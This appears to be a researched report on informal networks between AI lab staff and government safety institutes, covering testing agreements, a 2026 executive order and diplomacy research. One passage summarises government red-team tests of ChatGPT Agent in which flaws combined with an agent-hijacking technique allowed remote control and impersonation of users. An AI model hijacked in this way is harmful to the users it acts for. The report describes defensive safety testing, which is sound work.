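# Informal networks between AI lab staff and government officials in safety coordination

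## What are informal networks between AI labs and government, and what do they coordinate?

Informal networks between AI labs and government are the working and personal relationships between people who build advanced AI systems and officials who test those systems or make policy on them. They exist alongside a small set of written arrangements.

In December 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Under the 36-month arrangement, the company gives the government's AI Security Institute priority access to its frontier (most capable) models and exchanges technical information with the institute's staff. The memorandum is public, expressly voluntary and not legally binding.

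Suppose a DeepMind researcher notices something odd in a model a week before release and phones a former colleague who now works at the AI Security Institute. The memorandum does not require this call, and nobody outside will learn of it, but it may determine what the institute tests first. The institute has staff who could receive such a call. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to the institute.

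The two people on the phone have an informal tie, meaning a working or personal relationship that no rule, contract or chain of command requires. An informal network is a set of people in different organisations joined by such ties, with no one in charge. The memorandum is an example of negotiated safety coordination, this report's term for arrangements on AI safety that labs, governments or both reach by agreement. These range from testing agreements and voluntary commitments to treaties. People in AI governance disagree about whether informal ties help or damage that coordination.

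### The two institutes

Labs deal mostly with two government bodies. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it its current name in 2026. Its staff negotiate voluntary agreements with developers and test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government.

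The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before and after release. The American centre has far less money, about $10 million for 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

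Neither body can order a company to do anything. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, count the lack of regulatory powers among the defining features of the British, American and Japanese institutes. An institute that falls out with a lab may lose access to its next model, whereas a tax inspector can see a firm's books even when they are on bad terms. Institute staff therefore have a practical reason to stay on good terms with people at the lab, even if none of them had ever met before.

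### Four kinds of tie

Engineers have the most frequent contact. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company's technical staff held "frequent ad-hoc meetings" with UK AISI, about once a week, between May and August 2025. OpenAI was then preparing GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. UK AISI's testers attacked prototype safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again, filing more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in all.

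CAISI's team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, about half of their attempts got past those protections. An attacker could have remotely controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic's contact with both institutes began as consultations and grew into a standing partnership, with daily communication channels in critical phases, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

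Some of this contact is only partly informal. When a lab and a government assign staff to the same test, those staff have to talk to each other. Their working contact becomes an informal tie when they also meet ad hoc or stay in touch after the project ends, which no published agreement requires.

Some people in these networks know each other from earlier jobs, whether or not they share a current project. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. The New York Times reported that many of her colleagues turned down multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies for what some people call a government "tour of duty", a phrase that suggests they expect to leave again. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, but presumably he still knows people there.

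Direct contact between executives and senior officials involves far fewer people than engineers' contact with government, and it tends to concern which rules or institutions will exist rather than a particular model. UK AISI goes back to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. Around the end of April 2026, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order on frontier models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The president signed an order about five weeks later.

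Unofficial dialogues are the most organised of the four because they need a guest list and an agenda. Diplomats call official talks between governments track one, talks among private individuals track two, and talks that mix officials with private experts track 1.5. Lab staff can take part in the last two without binding their employers. Some meetings convened by governments come close to this form. In September 2024, UK AISI called companies and researchers to an invitation-only conference on safety frameworks, according to a notice on the AI Security Institute's blog. In July 2026, an international network of such institutes, with ten members including the US, Britain, Japan and the EU, met in Seoul alongside industry leaders and civil society groups (AI Security Institute, 2026).

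### Agreements, pledges and the June 2026 order

The institutes get access to unreleased models through testing agreements. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their agreements, so all five major US labs now took part, and that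 the centre had no permanent legal standing.

The British texts are vague about what staff will do. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, from July 2025, states that the collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, but leaves it to the people involved to set one up.

Companies can make voluntary commitments without giving officials access to anything. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. These documents would set out what the companies would do as their models became more dangerous. Three companies had published theirs when *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) came out, shortly before the network's first meeting in November 2024.

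On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a newer pledge at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the commitments as a continuation of self-regulation. The one-page accord commits the signers to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Some of the deadlines came only on 3 December, when officials met the companies again. The signers agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

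The third arrangement rests on Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order compels companies no more than the other arrangements do. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

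The same agencies had to design a voluntary review framework together with AI developers. Any developer may take part and none has to. One that does can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

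The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. It ties the 30 days to a model's release to partners, which comes before public release, though press accounts often describe the period as running up to public release, as Forlini (2026) does in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

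Before the figure was set at 30 days, a draft from May allowed up to 90, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Executives with access to the White House may have moved the number, but bargaining among agencies could have produced the same result, so the change is weak evidence of the executives' influence.

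These texts leave many decisions open, and informal networks mostly coordinate those decisions, such as when testers get a model and which version they get, how serious a flaw must be before a company delays a launch, and who else hears about the flaw. For example, the order has companies and officials choose trusted partners together, but there are no public criteria for the choice, as Mingyan Liu points out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Without criteria, who already knows whom probably affects which partners are chosen.

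Labs and government officials were also in contact before the framework existed. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave officials early access to a cyber model that month. At that point, the testing agreements were all that the two sides had in writing.

### Two expectations

Optimists about informal ties expect them to supply trust and information that formal channels lack. A company's written answer to a government question goes through lawyers and arrives late. An engineer who knows a government tester personally can mention a half-understood problem early, because she has some idea how he will react and whom he will tell. Whom he will tell matters a lot when access is voluntary. Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to agree to testing if they know the results will travel widely.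 Araujo and colleagues call the relationship between the institutes and leading companies productive and regard it as essential for testing models during development, when there is still time to add safeguards.

The opposite expectation is that close ties weaken enforcement and shut other people out. Araujo and colleagues report this worry too. Officials who are close to a company may have poor incentives when they oversee it, especially if the industry proposed the commitments being overseen, and a comfortable voluntary relationship may reduce support for real regulation. This danger is generally called regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. One remedy they suggest is for the institutes to be transparent and stick to research, standards and cooperation while other agencies regulate. They concede, however, that an agency with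 both the expertise and the power might write technically sounder rules. Adan and colleagues would limit companies to observer status in the institutes' network, because fuller membership might cause capture or the appearance of it.

Optimists predict that problems will reach officials sooner where people know each other, and that negotiations between acquaintances will get further than those between strangers. Pessimists predict that officials will respond more mildly to a breach by a well-connected company than to the same breach by an unknown one, and that outsiders will learn the terms late or never. All of these predictions could be true together. OpenAI learned of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent at once, and they were fixed a day later, which fits the optimists' view. OpenAI's public account came in September, about two months after the joint work in July. Fixing a flaw before publicising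 it is normal practice in computer security, so the delay proves little, but outsiders had to rely on the parties to tell them.

### Why direct evidence is scarce

Most contacts of this kind leave no public record. The public learns about the rest through company announcements, which favour successes, or from anonymous sources, who have their own reasons for talking. Even the official work that grows out of these contacts is hard to see. The New York Times reported that UK AISI keeps much of its research private. CAISSI, which lacked a permanent leader in November 2026, has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The same Associated Press story, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), adds that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, so some lines of authority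 within the government are now informal too.

Better records would still not show whether informal ties change how labs and officials behave, because people choose whom they befriend. A lab that takes safety seriously is likely both to hire people who already know the testers and to fix flaws quickly, so ties and good conduct would appear together even if the ties contributed nothing. Similarly, an official who is sympathetic to industry will keep more friends there and may enforce rules gently, but the friendships need not be the cause. Nobody can randomly assign acquaintances across half a dozen companies and two institutes to test for an effect. Formal access makes the effect of informal ties even harder to isolate. UK AISI's testers had non-public prototypes, model versions with guardrails removed and a view of the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors, and any of these might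 explain the better safeguards even if the weekly meetings contributed nothing.

Researchers in other fields have had longer to gather evidence. They have studied unofficial diplomacy and scientists' private contacts during the Cold War, and have compared how inspectors treat firms they know well with how they treat firms they don't.

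## How can personal ties help two sides reach an agreement?

Personal ties could help two sides overcome several obstacles to agreement, according to theories that come mostly from sociology and international relations and are older than AI policy. Negotiations can fail even when a deal would benefit both sides. Each side may hide what it would accept, or doubt that the other will keep its word. Officials may lack the time or technical knowledge to write workable terms. The people who could solve the problem may never meet, or contact may break off when both sides need it most.

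Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* sets out seven ways in which unofficial talks might influence governments. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises company founders on their giving, has helped fund US–China talks on AI and nuclear weapons, so it has a stake in the subject. It drew on historical studies and on interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers, and it presents the seven as possible routes, not as proven effects:

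- exchanging information, which may build trust or show that trust would be a mistake;
- solving technical problems and drafting texts on governments' behalf;
- building up a pool of experts whom governments can consult or hire;
- feeding ideas and people into official talks;
- keeping contact alive when a change of government ends official talks;
- drawing officials' attention to risks they have neglected;
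- opening backchannels (private lines of communication beside the official ones) for use in a crisis.

Founders Pledge thinks the strongest of these is drawing attention to neglected risks. A session costs $100,000 to $300,000, and a well-connected participant can take an idea from it almost directly to senior officials in several countries. That may get a subject onto the agenda, but two sides can agree that a problem is serious and still not reach a deal. Founders Pledge writes mainly about rival states, though it notes that private industry, including frontier AI companies, may share some of the benefits of exchanging information.

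### Private information

Negotiators have good reasons to bluff. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, explains that when countries are on the edge of war, a government that would never fight has as much to gain from threatening war as one that would, so the other side learns little from the threat alone. Similarly, a lab negotiating over testing has reason to exaggerate how much a delay would hurt it, and an official has reason to exaggerate how close the government is to legislating.

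People who know each other can overcome some obstacles to agreement because they talk differently in private. Organisers told Founders Pledge that Chinese participants in unofficial talks often read out prepared statements in the sessions and spoke more frankly over drinks. Participants also learn things that nobody meant to reveal, such as who gets to speak first and whether the others respect or ignore an eminent safety-minded scientist.

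Officials can use these conversations to test an offer by asking a private participant to suggest it as his own idea. If the other side likes it, diplomats can raise it officially, and if not, no government has suffered an embarrassing refusal. The method works because both sides generally expect participants to brief their governments afterwards. That expectation also makes the talks a convenient place to plant false information, so Founders Pledge advises checking what participants hear against other sources.

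Founders Pledge uses the Soviet biological weapons programme as an example of the harm that missing information can do. When the United States renounced such weapons and signed the treaty banning them, Soviet officials apparently thought it was a trick. Ken Alibek, who worked in the programme, wrote that they regarded defensive research at Fort Detrick, a US Army site, as a cover for offensive work, although their spies had found no concrete evidence of this. Founders Pledge suggests that more exchanges between experts might have prevented what followed, the largest biological weapons programme in history. That may be right, but information helps only if the person receiving it has some reason to believe it, and officials who could read a lack of evidence as proof of concealment might well have dismissed a friendly American scientist too.

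### Credible assurance

Suppose a government is considering a safety agreement with a lab. (The numbers here are invented.) The government gains 3 if the lab complies and loses 5 if it does not, perhaps because officials shelved a stricter rule in the meantime. If *p* is the chance of compliance, the expected gain from signing is 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 5, which is positive only if *p* is above 62.5%. The government puts the chance at 50%, so it should not sign.

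Someone at the lab then assures an official that the company will comply. How much this should change his estimate depends on how much more likely he is to hear it if the lab will comply than if it will cheat. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, he multiplies the odds of compliance by that ratio. A contact he has trusted for years would be reluctant to mislead him, so her assurance might be twice as likely if the lab will comply. That would raise the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, a 67% chance of compliance. A stranger would repeat the company's position in almost any circumstances. If his assurance is only 1.1 times as likely when the lab will comply, the chance rises from 50% to 52%.

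| Who gives the assurance | Times likelier if the lab will comply | Chance of compliance afterwards | Expected gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 50% | −1.0 |
| A stranger | 1.1 | 52% | −0.8 |
| A trusted contact | 2 | 67% | +0.3 |
| A contact who would vouch either way | 1 | 50% | −1.0 |

The trusted contact's assurance makes signing worthwhile, although one in three agreements signed on her word would still fail. Her assurance is enough only because the government was already fairly close to signing. If the government had initially put the chance of success at 30%, her assurance would have raised it to 46%, which is still too low to justify signing.

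The official also learns something if she declines to vouch. Suppose there is an 80% chance she would vouch for a party that complies and a 40% chance she would vouch for one that cheats. If the official asks her and she declines, the probability of compliance falls from 50% to 25%. Founders Pledge says that trust affects both what people initially believe and how much new information changes their beliefs, and that contact can lower trust as well as raise it.

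As the last row of the table shows, the official learns nothing from his contact's assurance if she would give it whether or not the lab meant to comply, however long he has known her. She may do this without being dishonest, because she believes her own management or wants the agreement very much.

Kydd similarly concluded that a side has more reason to believe a mediator who shares its interests than a neutral one, although neutral mediators are often thought to work best. A mediator who cares only about preventing war has an incentive to warn each side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession, even if this is false. Both sides can see this incentive, so neither has reason to believe her. A mediator who shares a side's interests would also tell that side when it was safe to hold out, so it can believe her when she warns that it isn't.

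In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with the British and Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and the Russians told Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the difference to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia, but acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with Milošević and the invasion threat was unimportant.

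Kydd's model is about willingness to fight, so it applies to compliance with a safety agreement only by analogy. By that analogy, the lab employee most eager for a deal may be the one whose assurances an official should discount most. The official would do better to ask someone who would mind if the government signed a bad agreement.

The risk of exposure can also make a go-between believable. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democracies risk more by deceiving the parties they mediate between, because a free press is more likely to find out. Private ties between labs and officials mostly lack that check. An engineer who misleads a government tester may suffer for it in their later dealings, but the press probably won't report it.

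### Joint problem-solving and drafting

Two sides that trust each other still need somebody to work out the terms. Founders Pledge calls unofficial help with this a "diplomatic subsidy", adapting a theory that lobbyists mostly do work for legislators who already agree with them and seldom change anyone's mind. Private experts can look for technical answers to political disagreements, settle definitions or write a first draft for diplomats to refine. They often have more time than officials and know the technology better. This work tends to come late in a series of meetings, after people know each other's positions. It may give one group of experts more influence than the rest of their field would think they deserve.

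The subsidy is also less clearly a benefit to officials when the drafter works for a company that the text would restrict. The June 2026 order gave AI developers this kind of role in designing the review framework. A lab's engineers may well know better than anyone how much testers can accomplish in 30 days, but their employer benefits from a low estimate.

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expert networks, explains why governments accept this kind of help. When a problem is technical enough, leaders may not know which policy serves their own country's interests. They turn to experts, often after a crisis has disrupted their habits, and the experts explain causes and effects, propose policies and identify points on which negotiators could agree. If members of one network advise several governments, those governments start from the same analysis and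 are more likely to choose compatible policies.

Haas calls such a network an epistemic community. Its members are professionals with recognised expertise who share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would change it;
- standards for judging evidence;
- a common policy project, which they pursue because they think it will improve human welfare.

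Testers at labs and at the government institutes use many of the same methods, so they plausibly share standards of evidence. It is much less clear whether they share beliefs about what makes AI dangerous, and Haas observes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the matter. Even when experts agree, the distribution of power limits what they can achieve. In the same journal issue, John Ikenberry studied the economic settlement between Britain and the United States after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights.

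The evidence for the theory is also rather narrow. Cross (2013) found in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that the idea had not developed much since 1992 and that most research consisted of single case studies of groups of scientists. Researchers who study one network at a time will probably choose networks that achieved something, so it is hard to judge how often networks fail.

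Officials can also work out terms directly with their counterparts abroad. *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (Keohane and Nye, 1974) defines "transgovernmental" relations as direct dealings between parts of different governments, without control or close guidance from cabinets or chief executives. Extensive personal contact among officials makes such dealings easier.

*The Real New World Order* (Slaughter, 1997) describes how the governors of 12 central banks formed the Basle Committee by a simple agreement among themselves. They met four times a year, decided by consensus and could not formally bind anyone. Yet in 1988 they adopted rules on how much capital every bank under their supervision must hold, and put the rules into effect at home. Regulators who work this way like to use memorandums of understanding, which don't need a head of government's signature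 or a legislature's vote. The AI institutes' agreements with labs take a similar form.

In her later book *A New World Order*, Slaughter (2004) argues that these networks help countries' rules converge. She cites the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who studied securities, antitrust and environmental regulators and found that their networks allowed cooperation that would otherwise have been impossible. According to Raustiala, convergence often makes a formal agreement easier to reach. But Slaughter concedes that the networks vary too much for anyone to support such claims systematically, and that she can at best generalise from clusters of examples.

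Slaughter's theory also applies poorly to ties between officials and companies. The networks she describes consist of government officials, whom voters can in principle hold to account. She is wary of looser networks that include private actors, because outsiders cannot tell who is exercising power on whose behalf.

A working network can replace an agreement. American antitrust officials promoted a network of competition authorities as an alternative to the treaty that other countries periodically proposed. The United States disagreed with many of its trading partners about antitrust policy and had a lot to lose in a formal negotiation. A lab that prefers regular phone calls with a government institute to a binding rule may have the same reason.

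### A broker between groups that do not meet

Some negotiations never begin because the people concerned move in separate circles. *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) explains why acquaintances connect such circles better than close friends do. Granovetter measures the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, its emotional intensity, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. He calls a tie a bridge if it is the only path linking two people and their contacts. Strong ties are almost never bridges, because if Ann is close to both Bob and Carol, Bob and Carol will probably meet, and news can then pass between any two of the three through the third. Nearly all bridges are therefore weak ties, though most weak ties are not bridges.

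Granovetter interviewed professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of 54 who had heard of their new job through a contact, 17% saw that contact at least twice a week, 56% less often but more than once a year, and 28% once a year or less. Most people have many more acquaintances than close friends and might hear most of their news from acquaintances for that reason alone, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Granovetter reported this objection but thought it inconclusive, since nobody had good data on how many acquaintances people have.

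He also reanalysed an experiment in which white Americans tried to get a booklet to a black stranger by passing it along a chain of people who knew each other. Half of the chains reached their target when the first white sender to pass the booklet to a black recipient described that person as an acquaintance, compared with 26% when the sender described them as a friend.

A person who changes jobs creates a weak tie between their old and new workplaces. Jade Leung, who went from OpenAI to UK AISI, presumably still knows people in both places, so an OpenAI researcher and a British tester who have never met can find each other through her. Granovetter suggests that maintaining weak ties may be the most important result of professional conferences.

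Brokers seem to help most when the chain is short. In the Boston study, 84% of the workers heard about the job either directly from the employer or through one other person. Those who heard through longer chains were much less likely to have a contact who put in a word for them.

Granovetter thinks trust works in much the same way. He proposes that people trust a leader when they know someone who can vouch for the leader from personal knowledge and, if necessary, intercede on their behalf. He offered this to explain why some neighbourhoods organise successfully and others do not, but he did not test it. It also fits poorly with his main argument. An acquaintance can carry a proposal from one circle to another, but the official in the invented example needed someone who knew the lab well and would not mislead him. Few people who are distant enough to connect two circles are also close enough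 to one side to vouch for it.

### A line that stays open in a crisis

Official contact tends to break down when relations worsen, but people who met at an unofficial dialogue still have each other's phone numbers. Founders Pledge describes a case in which such ties seem to have mattered. In the summer of 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. According to a former US policymaker who was then at the Defense Department, Chinese officials first raised this fear through track-two and track-1.5 dialogues with American institutions. The message reached the department's leaders, who called their counterparts on the official defence line to deny that an attack was planned. General Mark Milley reportedly reminded his counterpart, General Li, that "you and I have known each other for now five years" and promised that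 an attack would not come as a surprise.

Only one anonymous interviewee describes the part the dialogues played in this. If that account is right, unofficial contacts passed on the warning, but the reassurance came over an official line from a serving general who, unlike a private participant, could speak for his forces. Milley's acquaintance with Li may have made the promise easier to believe. But by the reasoning in the invented example, the promise should have counted for little if Li thought Milley would say the same before a real attack.

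Unofficial contacts can also outlast a government. Founders Pledge imagines a US president who makes progress with a rival country on the risks of a new technology, then loses an election to someone with no interest in continuing. The president's former negotiators join the unofficial talks and carry on for four years, so that the next sympathetic administration does not have to start again. They would have to be careful, because the Logan Act, a US law of 1799, makes some unauthorised negotiation with foreign governments a crime, and a hostile administration could make the meetings difficult to hold.

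### Friends who cannot bind their colleagues

Labs and governments are both divided internally. An official at the American testing centre may get on very well with a company that another agency distrusts, but he cannot commit that agency to anything. In the American system, several bodies can often block a policy that none of them could push through alone. Companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. An engineer who promises a tester two weeks with a model cannot stop her chief executive from bringing the launch forward.

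This objection does little to weaken the theories. Nye (2025), in *Transnational and Transgovernmental Relations*, treats the idea that states act as coherent units as a simplifying assumption of the realist school. In their joint article, Keohane and Nye argue that conflicts between departments encourage direct ties across borders, as officials find allies with similar interests in other governments. Slaughter describes states as "disaggregated" into courts, agencies and ministries that each deal with their counterparts abroad. Officials in her networks can only persuade one another, but each returns home with whatever authority the job carries. A friend in another government can therefore often secure his own agency's cooperation, which may be enough if that agency has to carry out the agreement.

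One personal tie is often not enough to make an agreement worth signing. Suppose the lab in the earlier example is now the side deciding whether to sign, with the same payoffs, and needs a 62.5% chance that three agencies will all comply. It puts the chance at 90% for two of them and 50% for the third. If the agencies decide independently, the chance that all three comply is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41%. A good friend in one of the more reliable agencies might make the lab 99% sure of that agency, but this raises the total only to 45%. If the lab instead has a trusted contact in the doubtful agency, whose assurance raises the chance there from 50% to 67%, the total rises to 54%, which is still too low for the lab to sign.

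With ties to all three agencies, the lab would at least learn which one is the problem, and perhaps why. The third agency may object only to a clause about who sees the test results. If the negotiators rewrite that clause and the agency's chance of complying rises to 80%, the overall chance of compliance reaches 65% and the agreement becomes worth signing. So contacts across several agencies are more useful than one very good contact, as long as the negotiators use what they learn to deal with the opposition.

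Personal ties could also help one side get around opposition within the other. Keohane and Nye point out that Canada, Israel, Nationalist China and Spain, though much weaker than the United States, took advantage of the size and divisions of its government. They knew what they wanted, while American agencies disagreed among themselves. The big AI companies are also smaller than the US government, and probably more united. A company with friends in several agencies can find out which agency is likely to object, and then take its proposal to a different one.

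## What does research on track-two diplomacy find?

Most researchers find that track-two talks help people prepare for negotiations but seldom produce an agreement by themselves. Track-two diplomacy is probably the best-studied attempt to reach agreements through private relationships. Scholars have followed such talks for decades, mostly in violent conflicts and above all between Israelis and Palestinians. Labs and government testing institutes are far friendlier with each other than the parties to those conflicts, so the findings apply to them only roughly, and more directly to unofficial talks on AI between Americans and Chinese.

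### How a dialogue works

Every dialogue needs a convenor to find the money, pick the subject and invite people both sides will accept. *Oslo and Its Aftermath* (Çuhadar and Dayton, 2012) mentions several convenors of Israeli–Palestinian talks, among them the American Psychiatric Association and Herbert Kelman, a Harvard scholar. From the 1980s, Kelman brought people close to Israeli decision-makers together with people close to the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO).

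*Track 2 Dialogues*, an evidence review for the United States Institute of Peace (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar 2023), describes a typical workshop as having 15 to 20 participants and an impartial facilitator. The participants are usually academics, journalists or other experts. The review classes talks among ordinary members of the two communities as track three, but Çuhadar and Dayton count a summer camp for young people as track two, along with the Pugwash meetings of Soviet and American scientists. A claim about what "track two" achieves may therefore cover very different events.

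In one model of dialogue, participants begin by blaming each other. They then explain the needs and fears behind their positions and look for any they share. They work on solutions only after that, and finish by planning what to do next.

Many dialogues have a non-attribution rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This lets someone suggest a concession without being publicly linked to it. A leak can embarrass people, and it can also endanger participants' families, according to *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr et al., 2013), for which a group of Princeton students interviewed 80 organisers and participants. American officials who seem to endorse a meeting with a group such as Hamas also risk a backlash in Congress.

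Non-attribution does not stop participants from briefing their governments, and some organisers brief officials themselves. In *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022), an organiser of talks on the war in Yemen describes working closely with the office of the UN special envoy, the official mediator. The office sometimes asked for a meeting on a particular subject or suggested questions for a meeting the organiser had proposed. When the group met outside Yemen, someone from the office observed, and the office always received a report afterwards.

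### How ideas reach official talks

Researchers judge track-two meetings largely by transfer, the movement of ideas, texts or people from unofficial talks into official negotiation or policy. For example, transfer occurs if an engineer and a government tester work out over dinner how labs should report a certain kind of flaw, and their procedure later appears in a signed testing agreement. A friendship formed at that dinner doesn't count as transfer, although it may be useful later.

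*Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (Cuhadar, 2009) compares four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives, on water and on Jerusalem. It separates effects on the negotiation process, such as what negotiators learned, from effects on the outcome. Because all four initiatives were part of the same conflict and used similar methods, Cuhadar could look for other reasons why some achieved more than others.

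The track-two initiatives Cuhadar studied affected the process more than the outcome. She found only one occasion when unofficial work shaped an outcome. The organisers had carried out their strategy well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was the political will to use it. One success is too few to prove that all three conditions are necessary, but if they are, organisers control only the first.

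Cuhadar also found that transfer worked less well when ideas or people reached only one of the two delegations. A plausible reason is that negotiators see a proposal as a compromise only if they know it came from a joint workshop. If the Israeli team presents a proposal that the Palestinian team has never seen, the Palestinians will probably take it for an Israeli demand.

Çuhadar and Dayton listed 79 Israeli–Palestinian track-two initiatives between 1992 and 2004, interviewed 19 practitioners and held two workshops with others. Most practitioners who wanted to influence official talks relied on inviting the right people, usually a mix of experts and politically influential people. But most had only a vague idea of how those people would change anything once they got home, and showed little interest in learning how official decisions were made. Practitioners also rarely coordinated with each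 other, partly because they competed for the same donors.

More direct methods seemed to work better, such as contacting the official mediators or sending key participants to the formal negotiations. One Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000, and the mediators tried out some of its ideas in the negotiations. This was a successful transfer by the usual measure, even though the summit failed.

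David Capie's work on Southeast Asia, cited by Fisher and colleagues, found that transfer is most likely in times of change, when decision-makers are looking for new ideas. By that reasoning, officials writing AI policy should be unusually open to unofficial proposals, because the technology changes every few months. Çuhadar and Dayton name Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy*, a 2007 RAND book on the Middle East and South Asia, as one of the few other works to examine effects on official negotiations at all systematically.

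Jones (2026) concludes in *The impact of Track Two diplomacy on international agreements* that track-two dialogues rarely lead directly to an official agreement. Traditionally, they have helped by opening contact between parties that may not even recognise each other, and by giving people room to consider new ideas away from the limits of official negotiation. During Tajikistan's civil war, for example, a track-two group agreed on principles for negotiating shortly before UN talks began in 1994. According to Allen and colleagues, the group helped define the issues, and some of the official negotiators already knew each other from it.

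### Oslo

The Oslo Accords are the best-known case of unofficial talks that became official. Israel and the PLO did not recognise each other at the time. Norway sponsored the first meetings, which were between Israeli academics and people affiliated with the PLO. Officials later took over the talks, and in 1993 the two sides signed a declaration of principles. Practitioners around the world regarded this as a major achievement, and many more unofficial projects followed.

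The agreement did not lead to a final settlement. In 1995, an Israeli extremist assassinated Yitzhak Rabin, the prime minister whose government had signed it. The Camp David summit failed in 2000, and the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising, broke out the same year. Dekel and Moran-Gilad (2021) count four failed rounds of negotiation on a final settlement between 2000 and 2014. They report a consensus that the two sides' positions on the core issues were too far apart, though analysts still disagree about whether poor organisation and unreadiness to agree also contributed.

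Some critics blame the method itself, arguing that Oslo relied too much on secret talks among elites and did too little to win over the public. Çuhadar and Dayton think this needs more study, because projects for ordinary people were also common after 1993. They counted 11 between Oslo and the intifada, compared with 32 for elites. Other analysts point to leaders who could not manage their own hard-liners and to the lack of an effective way to carry out the signed agreements.

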